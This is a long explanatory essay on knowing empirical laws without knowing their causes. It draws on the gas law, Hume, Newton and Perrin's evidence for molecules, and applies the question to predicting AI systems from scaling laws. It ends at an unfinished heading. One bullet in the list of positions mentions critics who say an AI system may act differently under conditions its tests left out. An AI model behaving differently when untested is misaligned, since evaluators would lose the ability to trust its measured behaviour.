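# Knowing laws without knowing ultimate causes, and what this means for predicting advanced AI

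## Laws, hidden causes and ultimate causes

An empirical law is a regularity, often a formula, that people establish by observation and use to predict new cases. Examples include Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and Ohm's law for electric currents. Someone can know such a law without knowing why it holds, and philosophers have long disagreed about how far science can explain such laws. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that science can trace many effects to a few general causes but can never discover what causes those causes. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers can measure how AI systems improve as the systems grow, and they use the resulting formulas to plan new ones, but they have no agreed explanation of why the formulas hold.

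### The gas law

A gas in a closed container has a pressure P, a volume V and a temperature T. Its amount, n, is a number of moles, and a mole is about 6.02 × 10²³ molecules. For most gases under everyday conditions these quantities obey the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here R is a constant, 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature in kelvins. A kelvin is the same size as a Celsius degree, but the Kelvin scale starts at the lowest possible temperature, about −273 °C. Halving a gas's volume while keeping its temperature the same doubles its pressure.

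Experimenters could find the ideal gas law without knowing what a gas is. Robert Boyle (1627–1691) and an assistant trapped air in a glass tube and compared the height of the trapped air with the pressure on it. *Molecular Model of an Ideal Gas*, a University of Central Florida textbook chapter, reproduces their data, which form a straight line when volume is plotted against one divided by pressure. Others found that a gas at constant pressure expands in proportion to its absolute temperature, and in 1834 the French engineer Émile Clapeyron combined results of this kind into a single equation. The constant in that equation, R, turned out to have the same value for oxygen, helium and every other gas, which nobody could have guessed from measurements on just one gas.

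The formula predicts new cases without a theory of what gases are made of. UCF takes a bicycle tyre with an absolute pressure of 7.00 × 10⁵ pascals at 18 °C and calculates its pressure on a hot day, at 35 °C. Because the volume and the amount of air stay the same, the pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature, which rises from 291 to 308 kelvins. The new pressure is 7.41 × 10⁵ pascals, an increase of about 6%.

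The law is accurate for thin gases well above their boiling point, but not for dense gases or gases close to turning liquid.

### The molecules behind the law

A hidden cause is something that produces a regularity but is not directly observed. The hidden cause of the gas law is the motion of many molecules, far too small for Boyle to see, that strike the walls of the container. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed this explanation in 1738. The physicist Michael Fowler derives the pressure from it in *Kinetic Theory of Gases*, starting with a single molecule.

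Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces back and forth at speed v in a cylinder of length L with a piston at one end. Each time it hits the piston its momentum changes by 2mv. It needs a time of 2L/v to travel to the far end and back, so the average force on the piston is 2mv divided by 2L/v, which is mv²/L. A real container holds N molecules that move in all directions. Only the part of each molecule's motion that points towards a given wall adds to the pressure there, and on average this part accounts for a third of the squared speed. Writing ⟨v²⟩ for the average squared speed, the result is:

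P = Nm⟨v²⟩ / 3V

If the molecules' average squared speed stays the same, P times V stays constant, which is Boyle's law. Deriving the whole gas law also requires assuming that the molecules' average kinetic energy (their energy of motion, ½mv² for each) is proportional to the absolute temperature. Cal State East Bay's teaching notes list this assumption among the five postulates of kinetic theory. Substituting it into the derivation gives PV = nRT.

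The derivation describes a mechanism, which is a set of parts whose interactions produce a regularity. Here the parts are the molecules and the walls, and the interactions are their collisions. The mechanism also explains why the law sometimes fails. Under the postulates, molecules are tiny and don't affect one another between collisions, but real molecules take up space and attract each other, which matters more in a dense gas. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals added a correction for each effect, and his equation works for most gases over a much wider range of conditions, but the sizes of the corrections come from measurements on each gas.

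A cubic centimetre of gas at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure contains about 2.68 × 10¹⁹ molecules. As Fowler recounts, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell saw in 1859 that using Newton's laws to track each one was hopeless in practice, and also unnecessary, because pressure and temperature depend only on averages.

### The next question down

The explanation by molecules leaves open why molecules behave as they do. Part of the answer is that atoms act on one another through the electromagnetic force, the force behind electricity and magnetism. One can then ask why that force exists and why it has the strength it has. Physicists may answer by deriving it from a more general law, but one can ask the same about that law. An ultimate cause would end the series by explaining the most general laws while needing no further explanation itself.

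Physicists can know the parts of a system and the force between them and still not see what a very large number of the parts will do together. A physics text from UC San Diego points out that knowing the electromagnetic force between the atoms of a gas such as helium or neon gives no hint that the gas may suddenly condense into a liquid.

### Three different claims about what we cannot know

A person who says that nobody really knows why gases obey the law could mean any of the following:

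- We cannot be certain that the law will hold tomorrow.
- We cannot know what produces the law.
- We cannot know what lies at the bottom of all laws.

People often run these together, although the reasons for them differ and so do the consequences.

Anyone who doubts that the gas law will hold tomorrow is questioning induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. However many gases have obeyed the law so far, we can suppose without contradiction that the next one will not. Discovering molecules does not remove this doubt, because a physicist who explains the law by molecular collisions still relies on induction to assume that molecules will keep colliding as they have so far.

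Doubt about what produces the law usually starts from underdetermination, which means that several incompatible accounts fit the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We can tell that she did not buy six oranges, but she could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

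Gases once presented the same difficulty. Fowler reports that most scientists did not accept Bernoulli's picture of molecules rushing about, and thought that gas molecules stay more or less in place and repel one another from a distance. Isaac Newton had already shown that Boyle's law follows from a picture of this kind if the repulsion is inversely proportional to the distance between the particles' centres. Boyle's measurements therefore fitted both accounts. The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, cautions that someone who believes the formula without believing in any mechanism has not offered a rival account of the hidden workings. The difficulty arises when the evidence supports more than one such account.

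How serious underdetermination is depends on whether it lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes transient underdetermination, which later evidence may resolve, from permanent underdetermination, which no possible evidence could resolve. The underdetermination between the two pictures of a gas was transient, since later evidence favoured the picture of moving molecules. It is much harder to establish whether any important scientific question is permanently underdetermined.

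A failed prediction does not by itself show which assumption was wrong, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century. Suppose the pressure in the bicycle tyre is lower than the gas law predicts. The law may be wrong, but the tyre may instead have leaked or stretched, or the gauge may be faulty. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, proposing a planet named Vulcan, but no such planet existed. The irregularity had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Newton's theory.

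Doubt that we can know the ultimate cause of all laws is narrower than doubt that we can know what produces a given law. A person can be sure that molecules produce the gas law and still think that nobody will ever find an ultimate cause. But someone who thinks that no hidden cause is knowable can't easily make an exception for an ultimate cause, which would presumably be hidden too. A person with either doubt can still be completely confident about what the pressure of a tyre will be on a hot day.

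### What a neural network is

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It does this through a long series of simple steps, each of which multiplies and adds numbers and passes the results to the next. Some of the numbers used in these steps are stored in the network. They are called weights, and they determine how the network responds to any input. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights or more. Engineers choose the network's layout, called its architecture, but they do not choose the weights one by one. The weights usually start as random numbers, so the network's guesses are worthless at first.

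Training adjusts the weights. The computer gives the network an example, such as the opening of a sentence from a book, and compares the network's prediction with the word that follows. The loss measures the error. In a common version it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct word, so a probability of 1% produces a loss of about 4.6 and a probability of 90% a loss of about 0.1. In a procedure called gradient descent, the computer then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − η∇L(θ⁽ᵗ⁾), where θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, η sets the size of a step and ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each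 weight. After very many repetitions, the network may translate, summarise or write programs. Although people wrote the training procedure and picked the data, nobody wrote the rules by which the finished network does these things.

### The question about AI

Researchers can chart a network's behaviour much as Boyle charted the behaviour of air. The best-known results are scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's loss to its size, data or computing power. Simon and colleagues list them as simple empirical laws and compare them with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm in physics. They also write that no unified scientific framework yet explains why or how neural networks do what they do.

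The analogy with gases fails in one respect. Boyle could not see molecules, whereas a researcher with access to a network can read every weight and record every step of training. Simon and colleagues write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." They attribute the difficulty to complexity, since the architecture, the data and the training rule interact in ways that are very hard to follow. In this respect a network is like the helium that may suddenly condense. Researchers can see its parts and the rule that changes them, but they lack a mechanism, meaning an account of how the parts together produce the behaviour.

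We can ask whether anyone knows, or could learn, why AI systems behave as they do, and separately whether predicting their behaviour requires that knowledge. The tyre calculation works without mentioning molecules, but someone who knew only the formula PV = nRT, and had never cooled a gas very far, would have no warning that it turns into a liquid when cold enough.

Philosophers and AI researchers have taken a range of positions that bear on these questions:

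- Hume held that science can find the laws by which nature works but never the ultimate causes behind them, and that mathematics does not remove this limit.
- Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly true of unobserved things, and that science has in fact found many hidden causes, atoms among them.
- Structural realists hold that science learns the relations among unobserved things but not what those things are.
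- Others hold that a law is only a pattern in what happens, with nothing behind it to discover.
- On mathematics, some hold that an exact formula gives a law support beyond the observations that it fits, and others that it only states those observations in a compact form.
- On trust, some hold that a long record of success is reason enough to rely on a law, and others that only knowledge of its cause can show where it will stop holding.
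- Simon and colleagues expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn, one that would, like the theory of gases, deal in averages and other summary quantities.
- Some forecasters hold that past trends in what AI systems can do are a good enough guide to what later systems will do, with or without such a theory.
- Some evaluators hold that careful tests of an AI system's behaviour can justify conclusions about its future behaviour, and their critics reply that it may act differently under conditions that the tests left out.
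- Many researchers in interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations, hold that they can find the causes by looking inside.

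## Hume's argument that ultimate causes cannot be known

Hume's claim about ultimate causes follows from his account of how people learn that one thing causes another. He divides what people reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. We can establish a relation of ideas, such as that three times five equals half of thirty, by thought alone, and anyone who denies it contradicts himself. The claim that the sun will rise tomorrow concerns a matter of fact. Someone who denies it is probably wrong but doesn't contradict himself, so pure reasoning cannot refute him.

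Many of our beliefs about matters of fact go beyond anything we see or remember. A man who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there, because he believes people make watches. Hume thinks every conclusion of this kind depends on a belief about cause and effect, and he asks where those beliefs come from.

### From billiard balls to ultimate causes

His answer, in paragraphs 6 to 12 of the *Enquiry*'s fourth section, leads to his claim about ultimate causes. The argument has six steps:

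1. An effect is a different event from its cause. When one billiard ball hits another, the motion of the second ball is distinct from the motion of the first.
2. We can therefore conceive of the cause happening without its usual effect. Both balls might stop dead, or the first might roll straight back, and neither outcome involves a contradiction.
3. Reason alone therefore cannot work out from a cause what its effect will be.
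4. Only experience shows which events follow which.
5. By comparing what experience shows, enquiry can trace many particular effects to a few general causes.
6. Enquiry cannot discover the causes of those general causes.

Hume expects readers to accept the third step easily when an effect is strange. Two smooth slabs of marble, placed together, are very hard to pull straight apart but slide sideways easily, and nobody new to physics would guess this by looking at them. When one billiard ball hits another, though, we tend to think we could have predicted the result at first sight. Hume puts this down to habit, which is so strong in familiar cases that we no longer notice it. He argues that even Adam, newly created and with perfect powers of reasoning, could not have inferred from seeing that water is clear and fluid that it could drown him.

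The theory of gases illustrates the fifth step. It derives Boyle's law from its premises by pure reasoning, but one premise is that a molecule bounces off the wall of its container, and reason alone gives no grounds for expecting it to bounce rather than stop.

Hume does not say how the sixth step follows from the rest. The most likely link is that we explain a law by deriving it from a more general one, and the most general laws have nothing further to be derived from. We know from experience that these laws hold, but by the third step, we cannot work out why through reason. Hume adds that geometry cannot explain them either, because it starts from laws we have already learned from experience.

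He names four principles as probably the last that science will ever reach:

- elasticity, by which a squeezed or stretched body returns to its shape
- gravity
- cohesion, which holds the parts of a body together
- impulse, by which one body passes motion to another when they collide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Newtonianism and Anti-Newtonianism* (2007) points out that all four principles belonged to Newton's physics. Physicists have since found causes for some of them. Hume calls the four principles "ultimate causes", but he also uses the word "ultimate" for whatever causes them. He describes only these deeper causes as "totally shut up from human curiosity and enquiry".

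The first five steps give good support to the view that every explanation ends with some law that people accept only because experience bears it out, but they do not show which laws those are. A physicist who discovered by experiment why solid bodies hold together would contradict none of the steps, because the explanation would then end at a different law. Hume's choice of four principles is a guess about the future of physics, and he acknowledges this by writing "probably".

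The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) held a view that conflicts with the second step. The paper *Universal Gravitation and the (Un)Intelligibility of Natural Philosophy* quotes his opinion that someone who fully understood a thing and one of its qualities would see how the quality arises from the thing. On this view, we can imagine the billiard ball stopping only because we know too little about billiard balls.

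Hume replies in section 7 of the *Enquiry* that nobody has ever observed in any body a power that ties it to its effect. If we could observe one, he argues, we could predict the effect without having seen it before. This covers the knowledge people have so far. To rule out knowledge they might gain later, Hume relies on the principle that all our simple ideas are copies of earlier impressions, meaning sensations or feelings. If we have never had an impression of power, we have no idea of power and don't know what we would be looking for. Someone who rejects this principle can grant that nobody has yet found such a power and still hope for the kind of explanation Leibniz wanted.

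### Bread and its secret powers

Later in the fourth section, Hume distinguishes how a thing looks from what it can do, using bread as an example. We can see and feel its colour, weight and texture, but Hume writes that we can never learn through the senses or reason which qualities make it nourishing. He attributes the nourishment to "secret powers". We still eat the next loaf without hesitation because we assume that things that look alike have the same hidden powers. Nothing we know about how bread looks connects it with nourishment, and a loaf's hidden nature could change while its appearance stayed the same.

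The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many investigators in Hume's time thought hidden qualities produced the visible ones. They could therefore have defended their expectations about bread by saying that the same look always comes from the same hidden powers. Hume replies that nobody has grounds for saying this is always so, because different hidden qualities might produce the same look.

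The bread argument gives good support to the claim that we cannot tell from appearances alone what produces a regularity, but much weaker support to the claim that we can never find out. Hume mentions effects that depend on a "secret structure of parts". He also observes that when opium fails to put someone to sleep, philosophers suppose that something hidden in the structure of parts prevented the usual effect, not that nature is irregular. If we trust experience at all, experiments can support a belief about hidden parts.

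If chemists found that starch makes bread nourishing, Hume could still ask why starch nourishes. He would then be asking for the cause of a cause, as he does with gravity, and the obstacle would no longer be that we can't tell what bread contains by looking at it.

### The problem of induction

When we expect the next loaf to nourish us, we assume that the future will resemble the past. In paragraphs 18 and 19, Hume asks what argument could justify this assumption and considers both kinds that his division allows.

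Pure reasoning cannot prove that the course of nature will stay the same, because it could change without any contradiction. We can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire, and of trees that flourish in December and decay in June.

Any argument from experience that the future will resemble the past is circular. Suppose someone says that the future has always resembled the past so far, so it will continue to. He is using past cases to support a conclusion about future ones, which is legitimate only if the future resembles the past, the very claim he set out to prove.

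Hume also points out that nobody expects all eggs to taste the same just because they look very much alike. People become confident about such things only after many trials with the same result. He finds this puzzling because, if the hundredth trial is exactly like the first, people should be able to reason to the same conclusion from one trial as from a hundred.

He concludes that our expectations come from custom, or habit. A child who has burned herself on a candle avoids the next flame without working through an argument about the uniformity of nature. Hume does not claim to have explained custom itself. He writes that perhaps we cannot find its cause either, so the limit he sets for physics also applies to his own science of the mind.

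Philosophers disagree about what the argument establishes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* describes several positions. David Stove argued that Hume's premises show only that conclusions from experience are never certain. Such conclusions can still be reasonable, since an argument can make its conclusion probable without proving it. Max Black and Brian Skyrms, among others, took Hume to be asking for a justification of induction but did not think the circularity was a serious problem. Don Garrett and David Owen read Hume as describing how the mind works. On their reading, he says we do not reach our expectations by argument, which leaves open whether those expectations are reasonable.

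Garrett and Owen's reading fits Hume's remarks fairly well. Hume writes that only a "fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. He is quite satisfied with it as someone who has to act, but as a philosopher he wants to know what inference from experience rests on.

On any of these readings, the problem of induction applies to laws as much as to ultimate causes. Anyone who gave up on ultimate causes because of it would have to give up on laws too, and Hume plainly thinks that science can find laws. He needs the argument about billiard balls to set ultimate causes apart from laws.

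### Newton and the cause of gravity

Hume put gravity among the principles that nobody would ever explain, but Isaac Newton had treated its cause as an open problem. Newton argued that any two bodies attract each other with a force that depends on their masses and on the distance between them. In modern notation, which he did not use himself:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between their centres, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

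The law of gravitation troubled supporters of the mechanical philosophy, who held that bodies act on one another only by contact, like the parts of a machine. Leibniz called attraction at a distance a miracle, because nothing in the nature of bodies explained it. *Universal Gravitation and the (Un)Intelligibility of Natural Philosophy* quotes a letter to the scholar Richard Bentley in which Newton, also uneasy, finds it inconceivable that lifeless matter should affect other matter without contact, unless something else passes the influence on.

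Newton wrote in the *Principia* that he had explained the motions of the heavens and the sea by gravity, but "the Cause of Gravity I have not yet assigned". He knew that the cause must reach to the centres of the sun and planets and act in proportion to a body's quantity of matter, whereas mechanical causes act on surfaces. But he had not managed to derive the cause from the phenomena, and he refused to invent one. He wrote *hypotheses non fingo*, which Philosophy Now's *Hypotheses Non Fingo* gives in the 1729 English translation as "I frame no hypotheses". The phrase comes from the *General Scholium*, an essay he added to the second edition in 1713, partly to answer Leibniz and the followers of Descartes.

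Newton used "hypothesis" to mean a claim that nobody had deduced from the phenomena. He still allowed hypotheses that could lead to experiments. In the *Opticks*, he suggested that a thin fluid called the ether might produce gravity through differences in its density, but he put this as a query because he had no evidence that the fluid existed.

In a note to the *Enquiry*, Hume praises Newton for admitting that the ether proposal was "a mere hypothesis, not to be insisted on, without more experiments". This suggests that more experiments might have settled the matter, yet Hume says in the same book that we would look for the causes of such principles in vain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton admitted that he did not know the cause of his laws and left it to further research, while Hume ruled out ever finding it.

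Hume's billiard-ball argument does not require so strong a claim. Suppose that experimenters had detected the ether and shown that its pressure drives bodies together. Gravity would then no longer have belonged on Hume's list, and people could have asked why the ether exerts pressure. Newton could search for the cause of gravity and still agree with Hume that every explanation stops somewhere. They disagree only about whether explanation stops at gravity.

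Newton and Hume also disagreed about what a force is. Newton thought gravity was a real cause of motion. Hume writes that when we talk of gravity we mean certain effects, without understanding any active power behind them. He bases this on his principle that ideas copy impressions, since we see bodies fall but never see the force.

Hume and Newton were closer on how firmly to hold a law. Newton's fourth rule of reasoning tells investigators to treat a law drawn from phenomena as exactly or very nearly true until new phenomena make it more exact or reveal exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this rule as anticipating Hume's view that no conclusion from experience is final, although there is no evidence that Hume knew the rule. Hume was more cautious than Newton about extending a law beyond the range of cases people have observed.

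### What Newton's success can show

Hume returned to Newton in the volumes of his *History of England* that run to the death of James II, published in 1754 and 1757 according to Merivale, who prepared an online edition. The passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with Boyle, an experimenter and supporter of the mechanical philosophy. Hume says this philosophy appeals to human vanity because it reveals some of nature's secrets and lets us imagine the rest. He writes that Newton seemed to reveal some of nature's mysteries but also showed the faults of the mechanical philosophy, and thereby returned nature's ultimate secrets to an obscurity "in which they ever did and ever will remain".

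Newton's success is good evidence for part of Hume's claim. Some people thought explanations by contact had revealed how nature works, but gravity did not fit such explanations. If those people were mistaken, nature's secrets had been obscure all along, as Hume's words "ever did" imply.

The words "ever will" are harder to defend. The failure of one kind of explanation does not show that every other kind will fail, unless it was the only kind that could have succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Hume accepted something like this, agreeing with the mechanical philosophers that only their programme could offer an intelligible explanation. *Universal Gravitation and the (Un)Intelligibility of Natural Philosophy* also finds a trace of the mechanical ideal in Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, where he requires a cause to be next to its effect in space and before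 it in time, as in a collision.

But in the *Enquiry* Hume denies that collisions are any easier to understand than other causes. If nobody can see why one billiard ball moves another, then explaining nature by contact never made it intelligible, and the failure of such explanations took away only an illusion of understanding. Hume's claim that ultimate causes will always remain obscure must then rest on the *Enquiry*'s own argument, because Newton's success does not support it.

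Hume also gives a good reason to distrust predictions of permanent ignorance. Near the start of the *Enquiry*, he writes that past failures do not justify despair in the sciences, because later generations may discover what earlier ones could not. He cites the progress of astronomy, where astronomers were long content to work out the motions of the planets, until someone (clearly Newton) determined the laws and forces that govern them. Before Newton, a pessimist could have used the astronomers' record to argue that nobody would ever find those laws.

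### Did Hume believe in hidden powers?

When Hume says that nature hides its secrets, he seems to imply that these secrets exist. Philosophers still dispute whether he believed they do.

Some passages suggest that he did. In the discussion of bread, Hume writes that nature conceals the powers on which the influence of objects "entirely depends", and he says much the same in section 5. In section 7, however, he looks for an impression that could give us the idea of power. He finds none in any single case of cause and effect, only a feeling that arises after many similar cases, when the mind passes by habit from one event to expecting another.

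He then offers two definitions of a cause, neither of which mentions a power in the cause. In one, a cause is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. In the other, it is an object followed by another, where the appearance of the first always brings the second to mind.

Galen Strawson and John Wright defend a reading called sceptical realism, on which Hume believed in real powers and denied only that we can understand them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Strawson distinguishes causation as it is in objects from causation so far as we know about it, and takes Hume's account to cover only the second. This reading would explain why Hume complains that his definitions rely on circumstances foreign to the cause, since he would have had little reason to complain if causation were nothing more than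 regular succession.

Sceptical realists have to explain how Hume could believe in something that, by his own account, we have no idea of. They answer that he distinguished between conceiving a thing clearly and merely supposing that it exists. Simon Blackburn objects that Hume uses this language too rarely for their reading to depend on it.

Kenneth Winkler and Peter Millican favour a regularity reading, on which Hume's word "cause" means nothing more in objects than regular succession. Winkler suggests that Hume's secret connections are further regularities that people cannot yet observe, for example because they are microscopic. He concludes that Hume took no position on whether anything stronger exists. Wright replies that this overlooks Hume's reason for saying that we are ignorant. We cannot infer an effect from its cause by reason alone, and a better microscope would not change that.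 Millican argues that some of Hume's later arguments depend on the regularity account.

A footnote in the *Enquiry* counts against using the bread passage as evidence of realism. Hume says in the footnote that he is using the word "power" "in a loose and popular sense", and he refers the reader to section 7 for a more accurate account. This does not show that he denied that powers exist. It fits well with Winkler's conclusion that Hume left the matter undecided, which needs less evidence than the claim that he firmly believed in powers or firmly denied them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved.

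The answer affects what kind of limit Hume has found. If the sceptical realists are right, ultimate causes exist but we have no access to them. Boyle had no access to molecules either, but no instrument will ever help us find ultimate causes. On the regularity reading, it is unclear what we are missing. Hume writes that when we try to conceive of the connection between a cause and its effect, we lack even "any distinct notion what it is we desire to know". On this reading, a physicist who asks what produces gravity can hope to find a more general regularity, but has no clear idea what else there would be to find.

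## The case that science has found hidden causes

Scientists have since explained all four principles at which Hume expected physics to stop, as well as how bread nourishes people. Scientific realists count these explanations as knowledge of hidden causes. If they are right, Hume went too far in his earlier *Treatise*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Hume and Newton cites a passage from the *Treatise* that puts the secret causes of what bodies do "beyond the reach of human understanding".

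### Hume's examples today

Cohesion comes from electrical attraction. An atom has a positively charged nucleus with negatively charged electrons around it. In table salt, each sodium atom has lost an electron to a chlorine atom, so the two carry opposite charges and attract each other. In diamond, neighbouring carbon atoms share electrons, which the nuclei on both sides attract. Attraction alone would make matter collapse. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter on the atomic scale developed in the 1920s, explains why it doesn't. An electron near a nucleus has a lowest possible energy, so it cannot spiral inwards, and no two electrons can occupy the same state, so atoms resist being pressed together.

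The same forces explain why a steel wire springs back. Let r be the distance between two neighbouring atoms and r₀ the distance at which their energy is lowest. Close to its lowest point the energy follows a parabola, and the force that returns the atoms to r₀ is:

F = −k(r − r₀)

Here k measures the stiffness of the bond. A wire full of such bonds pulls back in proportion to how far it has stretched, as Robert Hooke found in the seventeenth century. For larger stretches the parabola is a poor approximation, and Hooke's law fails. Rubber instead pulls back because its long molecules, jostling with heat, tend to curl up again after being pulled straight. Hume's single principle of elasticity therefore covers at least two mechanisms.

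Impulse turns out to be largely a case of elasticity. When two billiard balls meet, the electrons at their surfaces resist being in the same place. Both balls flatten slightly, spring back and push each other away. Total momentum stays the same throughout, which physicists derive from the more general principle that the laws of nature are the same everywhere.

Gravity has a different explanation. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, matter curves spacetime (space and time taken together), and a falling stone or a planet follows the straightest path available. The theory's central equation is:

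Gμν = (8πG/c⁴) Tμν

The left side describes the curvature, and Tμν describes the energy and momentum that produce it. On the right, the constant G sets the strength of gravity, and c is the speed of light. Where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, the equation gives Newton's law almost exactly. It also removes the action at a distance that troubled Newton, because changes in gravity travel through spacetime at the speed of light.

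Bread nourishes people mainly through its starch, which consists of long chains of the sugar glucose. Enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, break the chains apart in the mouth and gut. The blood carries the glucose to the body's cells, which combine it with oxygen:

C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6O₂ → 6CO₂ + 6H₂O

The reaction releases energy that the cells use to move, grow and repair themselves. Hume asked who could give the ultimate reason why bread is proper food for a man and not for a lion. Biochemists can give much of the reason. Cats, including lions, make little of the enzyme that digests starch, and they need nutrients that bread lacks, such as taurine, which humans can make in their own bodies.

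As Hume would have expected, a loaf's appearance doesn't show why bread nourishes us. Many millers add thiamine, a vitamin, to white flour, and the bread looks the same with or without it. But experiments have shown which hidden ingredients matter and what each does.

These explanations show that Hume's list of stopping points was wrong, but they don't refute his argument. Three of his four principles now follow largely from electrical forces and quantum mechanics. But all of these explanations except the one for gravity assume that atoms exist, which scientists accepted long before anyone could make an image of one.

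### Perrin's evidence for molecules

At the end of the nineteenth century, several leading scientists still doubted that atoms were real. One reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, was that no consistent model of an atom fitted the evidence. The light that gases give off seemed to require atoms that vibrate, but the way gases absorb heat seemed to require rigid ones. Some physicists proposed giving up hidden mechanisms and keeping only equations that relate things they could measure.

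The evidence that changed most minds came from Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid, which the botanist Robert Brown drew attention to in 1827. The French physicist Jean Perrin reviewed its history and his own experiments in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (1909), where he credits Louis-Georges Gouy with ruling out the obvious causes in 1888. The motion continued at night in a country cellar, so passing traffic did not produce it. Gouy took great care to even out the temperature, which should have stopped any currents in the liquid, but the motion hardly changed. Cutting the light a thousandfold made no difference either.

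Molecules would explain the motion. They strike an object from every side, and if the object is large, the blows almost cancel. On a very small grain, the remaining imbalance is enough to push it one way and then another.

Einstein (1905), in *On the Motion of Small Particles Suspended in Liquids at Rest*, turned this idea into a prediction that experimenters could test. He began with random steps. A grain is as likely to go left as right, so its average displacement is zero, but the squares of the steps are all positive and add up. The mean squared displacement along one direction therefore grows in proportion to the time t:

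⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt

D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how fast the grains spread out. To find it, Einstein imagined a steady force that pulls the grains one way while diffusion spreads them back the other way. The force moves each grain at a speed that depends on its radius, a, and on the liquid's viscosity, μ, which is its resistance to flow. If the molecular theory is right, the grains also behave like very large molecules and exert a pressure that obeys the gas law. When the two flows balance, D equals RT/(6πμaN), where N now stands for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole. Putting this into the first equation gives:

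⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πμaN)

An experimenter can measure everything in this formula except N. For grains one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, in water at 17 °C, Einstein predicted a typical displacement of about 6 micrometres in a minute. He added that the failure of this prediction would be "a far-reaching argument against the molecular-kinetic conception of heat".

Einstein's formula for Brownian motion seemed to fail at first. Victor Henri filmed grains of rubber latex and found that they moved almost three times as far as the formula predicted, and that a trace of acid slowed them dramatically. The French physicists who followed the question faced Duhem's problem of deciding which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. They decided that Einstein had made some unjustified assumption, and they kept attributing the motion to molecules. Perrin was struck by how little weight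 they gave to a theory.

Perrin suspected that the grains were part of the problem, because Henri had only estimated their size. He had learned to prepare nearly identical spheres of gamboge, a plant resin, and to measure their radius. His student Chaudesaigues marked the positions of such grains under a microscope every half minute. One set of measurements, in modern units, was:

- radius a = 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ metres
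- viscosity μ = 0.0011 pascal seconds
- temperature T = 290 kelvins
- time t = 30 seconds
- mean squared displacement ⟨x²⟩ = 5.02 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres

Solving Einstein's formula for N gives:

N = (8.31 × 290 × 30) / (3π × 0.0011 × 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ × 5.02 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 6.6 × 10²³

Longer intervals in the same series gave values between 5.9 and 8.9 × 10²³, and Perrin's average over several series was about 7 × 10²³. When he used sugar water, which is much more viscous, the grains slowed by roughly the predicted amount.

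Perrin had already obtained N in another way. Grains slightly denser than the liquid do not all sink to the bottom. They thin out with height, as air does above the ground. If n₀ and n are the concentrations of grains at two levels a height h apart, then:

ln(n₀/n) = Nm′gh / RT

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and m′ is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the liquid it displaces. Perrin counted grains at different heights and obtained a value of 7.05 × 10²³. According to the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he apparently did not know that Einstein had derived a similar formula.

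A third value came from radioactivity, with no grains or liquids involved. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had found that a gram of radium fires off about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles a second, and each alpha particle becomes a helium atom. A sample that has stood for long enough contains four substances emitting at that rate, so it produces about 1.18 × 10¹⁶ helium atoms a day. James Dewar measured the volume of this helium as 0.37 cubic millimetres a day. A mole of gas under standard conditions fills 22.4 litres, or 2.24 × 10⁷ cubic millimetres, so the number of atoms in a mole is:

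N = (1.18 × 10¹⁶ × 2.24 × 10⁷) / 0.37 ≈ 7.1 × 10²³

Perrin collected these results and others. The main ones were:

| Phenomenon | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6 |
| Brownian motion: thinning with height | 7.05 |
| Brownian motion: displacement | 7.15 |
| Brownian motion: rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
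| Charge on droplets in a gas | 6 to 9 |
| Charge carried by alpha particles | 6.2 |
| Rate at which radium decays | 7.05 |
| Helium produced by radium | 7.1 |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

### Why agreement counts for more than one good fit

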